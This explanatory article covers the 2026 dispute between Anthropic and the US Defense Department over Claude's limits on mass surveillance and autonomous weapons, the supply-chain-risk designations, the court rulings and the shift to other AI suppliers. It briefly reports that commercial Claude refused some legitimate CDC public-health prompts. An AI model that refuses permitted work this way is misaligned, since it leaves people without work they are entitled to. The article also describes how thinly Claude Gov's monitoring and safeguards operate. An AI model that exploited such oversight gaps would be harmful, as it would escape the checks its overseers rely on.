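# Anthropic's Pentagon contract and the dispute over limits on military use of Claude

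## What did the Pentagon buy from Anthropic, and what did the terms forbid?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company could bar the military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic kept both limits in its terms, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from procurement. As of December 2026, two federal courts have reached opposite results on two separate designations, and the department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

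Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its board weigh safety and social effects alongside profit. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which learns patterns from huge amounts of text and then produces text, code or analysis on request. With the right tools, Claude can also act as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little direction. The customer is the Pentagon, or the department. It has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and the court papers use that name.

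### The July 2025 award

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), which are chains of tasks that a model works through largely by itself. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would adapt models already on the market.

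The public notices give the same terms for all four companies. In the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the entries for Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase (apparently the contracting name for xAI) match word for word apart from names, places and agreement numbers. OpenAI's notice, which is not in that day's list, gives the same value and first payment. So the department had signed up four suppliers for the same kind of work rather than picking Anthropic over its rivals.

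Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this type of agreement as a flexible but legally binding way for the department to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts. It is called "other" because it is not a standard procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement.

The $200 million usually reported in the press is the most the department could have paid over the life of the agreement. When it signed, the department obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 from its research budget, or one percent of that maximum. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a copy of the federal award record last modified on August 15, 2025, still lists $2.0 million as the total. It is unclear whether the department committed more before relations broke down six months later. The amount spent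 is also unknown, because obligated money may not all be paid out. The department's notice gives an estimated completion date of July 2026, but HigherGov lists a term running to July 14, 2027, which fits the two years that Anthropic announced. The earlier date may apply to the first funded piece of work.

Either sum was small for Anthropic. In its report on the cancellation at the end of February, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. The contract's full ceiling is about one percent of that, so the money at stake in this one agreement poorly explains how hard Anthropic fought.

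In its announcement, Anthropic promised to work with the department to find where advanced AI could help most, and then to build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models given extra training on the department's own material. It would also help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange performance data and feedback from operations. Much of this work was exploratory. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit that March, describes the company scoping possible uses and "eventually" designing a prototype service for the department. According to the complaint, officials told Anthropic during this work that Claude was the best solution for some of the proposals. But the pilot seems to have gone beyond planning in at least one area. A New York Times explainer, *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With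 Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), reported that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the $200 million program to analyze imagery and other intelligence.

### Claude was already on classified networks

Most military use of Claude came by another route and began earlier. US intelligence and defense agencies have used the model since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin issued the ruling in San Francisco on August 27, 2026. Except where noted, neither side disputed the facts set out in its opening section.

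The Pentagon got Claude mainly through Palantir, a data analytics company whose software the government had already approved for classified operations. Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024. Palantir built Claude into the software its military and intelligence customers were using, so they could run the model on classified networks to sort through large volumes of data. Because Anthropic supplied Claude through a contractor, its restrictions reached the Pentagon through the terms that such partners accepted.

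Since March 2025 the department has also used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, again through partner platforms. Anthropic developed the models with feedback from those customers, who wanted better handling of classified material, better proficiency in certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors for the Pentagon, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, cleared Claude for cloud workloads at the highest security levels below classified. In August 2025 the GSA agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The two restrictions were in force throughout, and the district court found that before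 the dispute the Pentagon had not treated them as a sign of any national security risk.

By early 2026 the military depended on Claude more than the July 2025 award alone would suggest. In a February 26 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses (Anthropic, 2026). Claude was then reportedly the only frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, on the department's classified systems. Days later, people familiar with the technology told The New York Times that US forces were using Claude in the war against Iran.

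### What remained of Claude's safeguards

The version of Claude that ordinary businesses buy has three layers of protection. Claude Gov kept each of them only in part.

The first limit on Claude's use comes from training. Anthropic uses "alignment" techniques during training to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably, and one visible effect is that Claude refuses some requests. The effects of this training stay with the model wherever it is deployed. However, Anthropic deliberately made Claude Gov more permissive, and the company's complaint describes these models as less prone to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. By contrast, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for public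 health work.

The second layer is a set of safeguards that monitor the model in use. On commercial Claude, they can detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block answers or change the model's behavior.

The remaining layer is the usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with Claude. For commercial customers, the other two layers back up this policy. Anthropic looks for violations, and under its 2024 policy it could "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access. For the department, however, the district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". It found that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technologically and had no direct view of how the department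 used the model.

Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and after that the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. Updating it means replacing it entirely with a newer Claude, and the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone may use it in operations. These findings call for some caution because they rest largely on declarations from Anthropic's side, but the government had every opportunity to contradict them and submitted nothing that did.

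Training Claude to refuse forbidden requests could only partly have made up for the limits of monitoring. A model works from the prompt it is given, and a request to match names across two databases looks much the same whether it serves one lawful investigation or a program covering millions of people. Trained refusals can also fail in either direction, as the CDC found. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else. It could then presumably have protested, sued or withheld the next model, like any supplier whose contract had been broken.

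### What the policy said

Anthropic's public terms always contained more than two prohibitions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, 2024, barred customers from producing or designing "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to cause harm". Its section on law enforcement, censorship and surveillance forbade them to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent, and listed facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples. The policy does not contain the words "autonomous" or "mass surveillance". Anthropic's complaint states that the policy "has always prohibited" lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and mass surveillance of Americans. That is right in the sense that much wider bans covered both. As separate, named restrictions, the two are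 what remained after Anthropic lifted other limits for the military.

Anthropic could lift these restrictions because the policy lets it sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The first exceptions were narrow. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

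By January 2026 the military version had become considerably looser. It permitted:

- analysis of foreign intelligence;
- offensive cyber operations;
- certain kinds of intelligence collection.

The district court gives these as examples, so the full list may well be longer. The court found that the version for the department "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" at all times. It took that phrase from a declaration that Anthropic had filed, and its order does not reproduce the clauses themselves. Little of the exact wording is public, though it matters in a dispute about where the limits lie.

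The public policy has since become more explicit about weapons. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, forbids customers to "integrate weapons onto drones, vehicles, or any unmanned or autonomous platforms". It also bans software for targeting and fire control, extends the ban on tracking people to the analysis of data already collected, and keeps the clause on government contracts. Because this text is newer than the dispute, it can't be used to establish what the department had agreed to, but it does show how far the ordinary terms are from the military ones. Private customers may not use Claude for battlefield management, while the department was using it for operational planning.

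### How far the two restrictions reached

Both restrictions were narrower than their short names suggest. Anthropic's complaint explains lethal autonomous warfare as fielding weapons "that may kill without human oversight". On that reading, the restriction did not stop the department from using Claude to support military operations in which people made the decisions to kill. The restriction on mass surveillance of Americans covered surveillance at scale of "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they are. It did not cover spying on anyone else or, it seems, surveillance of an individual American suspect, although other terms might have applied to the latter.

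The complaint's explanation of the restrictions does not specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon, or how many Americans a program must cover before it counts as mass surveillance. A contractor and a general might disagree, for example, about whether a commander who approves a list of targets in seconds is exercising oversight.

Anthropic gave different grounds for the two limits. It objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and the same prompt can produce different answers because a model draws each response from a range of probable ones. Anthropic had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous use and said that "at least at present" the model could not do such work responsibly, so this objection could lapse as models improve. The objection to mass surveillance was partly technical,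 since errors spread further when a machine handles data on millions of people. But Anthropic's main concern was civil liberties, because Congress wrote the existing surveillance laws before anyone could collect and analyze information so quickly, and better models would make that concern more pressing.

*Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), a statement dated March 5, described the two restrictions as exceptions for broad areas of use that left operational decisions to the military. The technical facts support this up to a point, because a company that cannot see the prompts or switch off the model cannot veto an operation in progress. But a contract can still constrain a customer that intends to honor it. A military lawyer who read the terms would have had to tell commanders that two kinds of use were off limits, even where the law allowed them.

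The department had worked under such terms for about two years. Anthropic had advertised them in its July 2025 announcement, listing "strict usage policies" among the things that made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. That fall, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and the department asked for a contract that would instead allow "all lawful uses".

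## Why did the negotiations fail?

The department demanded "all lawful uses" during talks about a fairly ordinary expansion, adding Claude to GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. The talks began in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the D.C. Circuit. The "all lawful uses" clause would have covered the military, the department's contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by late February Anthropic was the only one of its peers still not supplying the platform.

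Anthropic already had poor relations with the Trump administration. It had pushed for state AI laws while the White House was trying to avoid a patchwork of them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its own favor, which Anthropic denies. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* describes another dispute, in September 2025, over Anthropic's refusal to let federal law enforcement contractors use Claude for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens.

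### Emails, drafts and a new rule

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is the department's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer. They exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026.

A hypothetical question soured the talks early. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Amodei about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Claude could help to stop, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. A defense official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar story about an intercontinental ballistic missile, but placed it in January. The official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic. Michael later told the district court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's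 leaders said the department would have to call "in real time" for permission to go beyond one of the restrictions. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations.

Amodei then fell ill, which helped delay the talks by weeks, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). During the delay, the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, turned his negotiators' demand into a general rule. In his January 9 memorandum on the department's AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. After that, Michael presumably could not have accepted Anthropic's two limits without asking Hegseth for an exception.

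On January 14 Michael wrote to Amodei that he hoped they were "closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei had not revised his position, and in a long email the next day he explained the limits again. He said they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. Michael answered that the guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) also quotes him rejecting an attempt by Amodei to treat defensive weapons differently, saying "there is no distinction in our world".

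Michael owned stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, as The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) notes. That was a conflict of interest, but it probably doesn't explain the department's position, since Hegseth's memorandum covered every AI supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democratic governments, and Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Both negotiators complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press. By February 15 Amodei had written to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces part of that email.

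### What did Anthropic ask Palantir?

On January 3 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the military reportedly used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Michael said on a podcast in March that Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid whether its AI had been involved, and that the department was shocked to realize how much it relied on one company (Fortune, 2026). In his March 2 memorandum justifying the designation, he wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. He later told the district court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the "propriety" of the use.

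Anthropic calls the episode a misunderstanding. Amodei told Hegseth that Anthropic had raised no concerns with Palantir and that the two companies had discussed only routine operating matters. Before the government took any action, he also confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in that operation. The government doesn't dispute that he did so.

The executive may have doubted that Claude was capable of the task, or that the raid was legal or moral. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell which from the government's record, and Michael did not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. A question asked after one raid is weak evidence that a supplier would interfere during the next, particularly a supplier that cannot switch its model off. Still, the department had reason to worry about its dependence.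 Military planners buy software from Palantir and may have no direct relationship with the companies whose models run inside it. Semafor reported that planners feared discovering a restriction in the middle of an operation.

### The deadline

Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government accepts, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he would love to work with Anthropic and called its concerns "understandable". But he added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

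He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the department might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defense needs.

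Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They are hard to reconcile as judgments about the company, since the department would be unlikely to force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply its most sensitive systems. But they were compatible as bargaining tools, because either would have made keeping the restrictions very costly or impossible. The second threat may have been weaker, as Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026) noted that such an order might be on "murky legal ground".

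Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. In a statement, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. But he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and said in the statement that the department had the right to choose one. In an email to Michael the same day, he wrote that the department's proposed language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

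At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Michael was still trying to reach Amodei in the last minutes, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic's executives told him that Amodei was meeting his leadership team and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m.

### Autonomous weapons

Anthropic objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei compared AI systems with the people they would replace, saying that without proper oversight the systems could not "exercise the critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. On this view, Anthropic was acting like a manufacturer that refuses to certify a part for a load it has not been shown to bear. Anthropic also knows more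 than any customer about how the model was built and where it tends to fail.

The department replied that it already had a policy for such weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. Michael is one of the officials involved in the first approval.

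These are serious requirements, and the department can test a complete weapon in ways that Anthropic cannot. But the directive is not a substitute for Anthropic's restriction. "Appropriate" judgment doesn't have to mean that a person approves each strike, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Under a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", each revision would have applied automatically, whereas changing Anthropic's clause would have required both sides to agree.

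The missile question is a poor test of the restriction, which concerned weapons that may kill without human oversight, because an interceptor can destroy an incoming missile without killing anyone. It is still the department's best example, since nobody wants a commander to consult a contract while a warhead is in flight. Michael was right that the same weapon can often attack or defend, but the department's own directive distinguishes between uses. It exempts from senior review certain operator-supervised systems that protect bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that exemption could have served as a model for a written exception in the contract.

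### Surveillance

Anthropic's argument on surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He objected to the "all lawful uses" standard because US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out.

The main legal gap concerns data the government buys. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. Both mostly regulate how the government obtains information. But phone apps and advertising companies record where people go and what they read, and data brokers sell these records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to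 get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. The House passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

The same agency said that its staff had searched its purchased location data for phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. At that pace, the effort each search takes protects most people. Amodei worried that a capable model would remove this protection by combining location records, browsing histories and social ties into a profile of each person, for the whole population at once. Each record might be lawful to buy and harmless by itself. Anthropic also warned that Claude could collect more about Americans than the user had intended, a reliability problem that a well-meaning analyst might not notice.

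The department answered, with some justification, that existing law and policy already limit what it may do to Americans. Rules approved by the attorney general restrict what its intelligence units may collect, keep and share about Americans, and courts and congressional committees can investigate abuses. A private company has no comparable authority to decide which lawful intelligence work goes too far. If Congress has left a gap, the usual remedy is a new law, which would bind every supplier and agency, while Anthropic's clause could bind only users of Claude.

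The dispute makes more sense if both sides cared about uses of Claude that were lawful and that the department might one day want. If the law already forbade everything Anthropic meant by mass surveillance, the department would have given up almost nothing by accepting the clause against it. Anthropic would likewise have lost little by removing the clause if the department had no plans for such surveillance. Either side's claim that its preferred wording would change little in practice is therefore a weak argument for that wording.

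One reported detail supports this reading. Parameter, citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks broke down after officials asked Anthropic to delete language about "analysis of bulk acquired data". That phrase describes the gap in the law almost exactly. The request doesn't prove that the department was planning a program aimed at Americans. Intelligence agencies routinely analyze large collections of foreign data that include some Americans, and a careful lawyer might fear that the phrase would restrict this work too. But a narrower phrase could have addressed that fear, and deleting the words would have removed Anthropic's protection where the law offered the least protection.

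### Who decides, and was it a veto?

The department's broader argument about authority underlay both disputes. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the secretary, and Congress funds and oversees the military, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* likewise argues from outside government that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials, and that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. On a practical level, if every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden missions, planners would have to check several lists before using a system built from several companies' models.

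Anthropic could answer much of this by saying that it claimed no right to the department's business, and that refusing to sell a product for some uses is not the same as controlling the military. The department could buy from someone else. That argument is weaker when there is only one supplier, and Claude was then the only frontier model in use on classified systems, so Anthropic's terms limited what the military could do with any such model there. Alternatives were coming, because xAI had recently agreed to supply its model for classified work under the "all lawful purposes" standard, and OpenAI and Google were negotiating. The department would have faced the limits only for a while, but moving classified work to another model takes time, and US forces were about to go to war with Iran.

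Hegseth's word "veto" overstates what a fixed restriction does. If a commander had broken the terms, the operation would have gone ahead and the legal argument would have followed. Military lawyers would probably have kept commanders well away from a vague boundary, which is a real drawback, but one that comes from a rule known in advance.

A commander who needs an exception by telephone has to wait while someone at Anthropic decides whether to grant it. When the government had to explain its claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role", Michael cited the company's alleged offer on December 4 to consider exceptions in real time. If he remembers the meeting correctly, Anthropic was trying to make its limits more flexible but made them look like control over operations. Agreeing on exceptions in writing beforehand, for missile defense or anything else, would have avoided most of the problem.

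Anthropic also had some power over future models, because it could decline to supply the next one or train it to behave differently. The D.C. Circuit later gave this weight, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Yet any company that keeps improving a model has this power, even if it has signed an "all lawful uses" clause. The department could reduce that power by keeping several suppliers and testing each new version, but deleting Anthropic's two restrictions would not have affected it.

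### How close were they at the end?

The court's ruling and press accounts quote only fragments of the last drafts, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two sides still were. As Amodei read the department's February 26 language, Anthropic would have lost both restrictions by accepting it. The practical loss of control would have been smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic could see little of how the military used Claude and had little ability to enforce the restrictions. But it would also have given up its only legal ground for objecting, and it told the court that separating Claude from these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. Accepting the language would also have made it harder to keep the restrictions when another government asked to remove them.

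If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, it would have given up two uses of one company's model, neither of which it has said it needed. The precedent would have mattered more, because Hegseth had ordered seven weeks earlier that every AI contract include the disputed clause. An exception for Anthropic would have given OpenAI and Google, which were still negotiating, a reason to ask for their own.

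The two sides kept trading drafts after Hegseth's announcement. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei that he had gone over the latest version with the department's lawyers and added, "I think we are very close here". He appears to have attached new contract language, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) later reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had come very close to a deal that would have satisfied both sides. But Hegseth's formal decision to designate the company was dated March 3, and Anthropic received the notice later on March 4.

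## What did the government do, and what were the effects?

The government took five measures against Anthropic within a week. They bound different people and differed greatly in scope, though press reports often described them as a single "ban" or "blacklisting".

| Date (2026) | Measure | Whom it bound | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump's post on Truth Social | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon |
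| February 27 | Hegseth's post on X | Every company that does business with the military | "Any commercial activity with Anthropic", military or not |
| March 3 | Designation under Section 3252 | The department and its suppliers | Purchases for national security systems |
| March 3 | Designation under Section 4713 | The department and its suppliers | The department's purchases of information technology more generally |
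| March 5 | Removal memorandum | The department's offices and, through their contracts, its suppliers | All of the department's systems and networks, within 180 days |

In his post, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. In a separate post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", told his department to designate it a supply chain risk, and added the ban on contractors' dealings with it. Neither post cited a law. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, described the use of Section 3252 against an American company as apparently unprecedented. It named Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei as earlier targets.

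Anthropic received the formal designations on March 4. Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of the department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon. It gives the secretary no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business. Section 4713 also covers ordinary information technology, so the department could use it to keep Claude out of an unclassified logistics system.

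The department's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering its offices to remove Anthropic's products and to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts". Press reports dated the memorandum March 6, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dated it March 5.

### A contractor with two uses for Claude

Trump's order applied to agencies, so it did not directly bind the companies that supplied them. If a company sold the Pentagon a program with Claude built in for sorting intelligence reports, the Pentagon would have had to stop using the program after the phase-out unless the company replaced Claude. The company's accountants could still have used Claude to check invoices.

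Hegseth's post would also have applied to a military contractor whose accountants used Claude. An office subscription is commercial activity with Anthropic, so the contractor would have had to cancel it or lose its military business.

The Section 3252 designation covered the intelligence program but not the accountants. Under the department's rules, the exclusion can extend to equipment that a contract requires the contractor to use, or to use significantly in doing the work, but not to equipment acquired "incidental to a contract". If the company also sold the department an ordinary scheduling system containing Claude, Section 4713 could exclude that as well.

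Programmers who used Claude to write the intelligence program would be a harder case. Their subscription might count as incidental if the contract did not specify their tools, even though code written by Claude would end up in a military system. Trade associations told the district court that their members had "no clear guidance" on such products. The removal memorandum increased the uncertainty because it applied to all defense contracts, including those that did not involve a national security system.

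A cautious company might have cancelled the accountants' subscription anyway. Mortlock and colleagues advised that Hegseth's ban appeared to exceed the law but "could be enforced informally". The department has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could have stopped giving work to a company that ignored the ban. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it when the district court ruled in August.

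### Lost business and fast growth

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Internal State Department messages told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The following week the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to the company. On March 26, a preliminary injunction from the district court suspended all the measures except the Section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit can review.

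The fate of Anthropic's contracts is less clear. Press reports at the end of February described the $200 million agreement as cancelled, but the government later argued in court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The court attributed the lack of terminations to the injunction.

Ten defense companies backed by J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, an investor at the firm told CNBC, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers, and expected little disruption because it did not depend on any one model. Microsoft's lawyers, however, concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the department.

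Anthropic also lost business outside defense. One of its partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it to express doubts about working with it. It estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other department-related clients. It put the total loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue.

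Even so, the company grew very quickly. In February, it was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue for the year. In the documentary *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), Amodei said Anthropic had recently become the AI company with the most revenue and the highest valuation. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July. If Amodei and Todd are both right, Anthropic's share was probably at least half.

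The government cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that the measures had done the company little harm. But Anthropic's estimate of the harm assumed that all the measures would stay in force, and most lasted only four weeks. The company's growth therefore doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, though it does show that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer.

### Claude in the Iran war

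US forces were still using Claude when they attacked Iran on February 28, the day after the two posts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in mid-March that the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations there. The department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off them.

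The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that ran Claude, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*. That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many people would have been working in parallel.

One strike that day killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in the town of Minab. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played. He added that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

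Both remarks are consistent with what the court found about Anthropic's terms and technology. The company cannot see the military's prompts, and its restriction on autonomous warfare would not have stopped an officer from approving a mistaken target that software had suggested. Neither fact shows how carefully anyone could review a target at that pace.

Nobody has shown that Claude caused the error. In *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*, Pamuk and Singh (2026) reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, but that the Pentagon had not acknowledged any findings. On the radio program Science Friday, the journalist Karen Hao cited US officials who thought AI was unlikely to have been at fault. But later, in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", Newsweek (November 2026) described reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence,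 ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings.

### The missed deadline and the new suppliers

Hegseth had given the department at most six months to stop using Claude, a period that ended on August 27. The 180 days set in the removal memorandum ended on September 1. The department missed both deadlines. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The court's injunction had not caused the delay, since it expressly left the department free to change suppliers. On October 5 the BBC reported that the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven.

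OpenAI and xAI took over much of the classified work. In June the department was testing their models and Google's as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were running in Maven, which Michael said had moved off Claude "months ago". On August 31, the two models also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). That platform handles unclassified work and had never offered Claude.

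Michael said that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He led the negotiations and owned stock in xAI, so he is hardly neutral. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But that official attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not yet run agents or work inside an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. Michael argued more convincingly that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whichever company made it.

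### Talks about Mythos

While the department was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive."

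The district court cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so part of the department was apparently adopting Mythos while the rest was under orders to remove Anthropic's products. An agency might reasonably accept a risk in a tool that looks for software flaws but not in a targeting system. The government gave the court no evidence for that or any other explanation.

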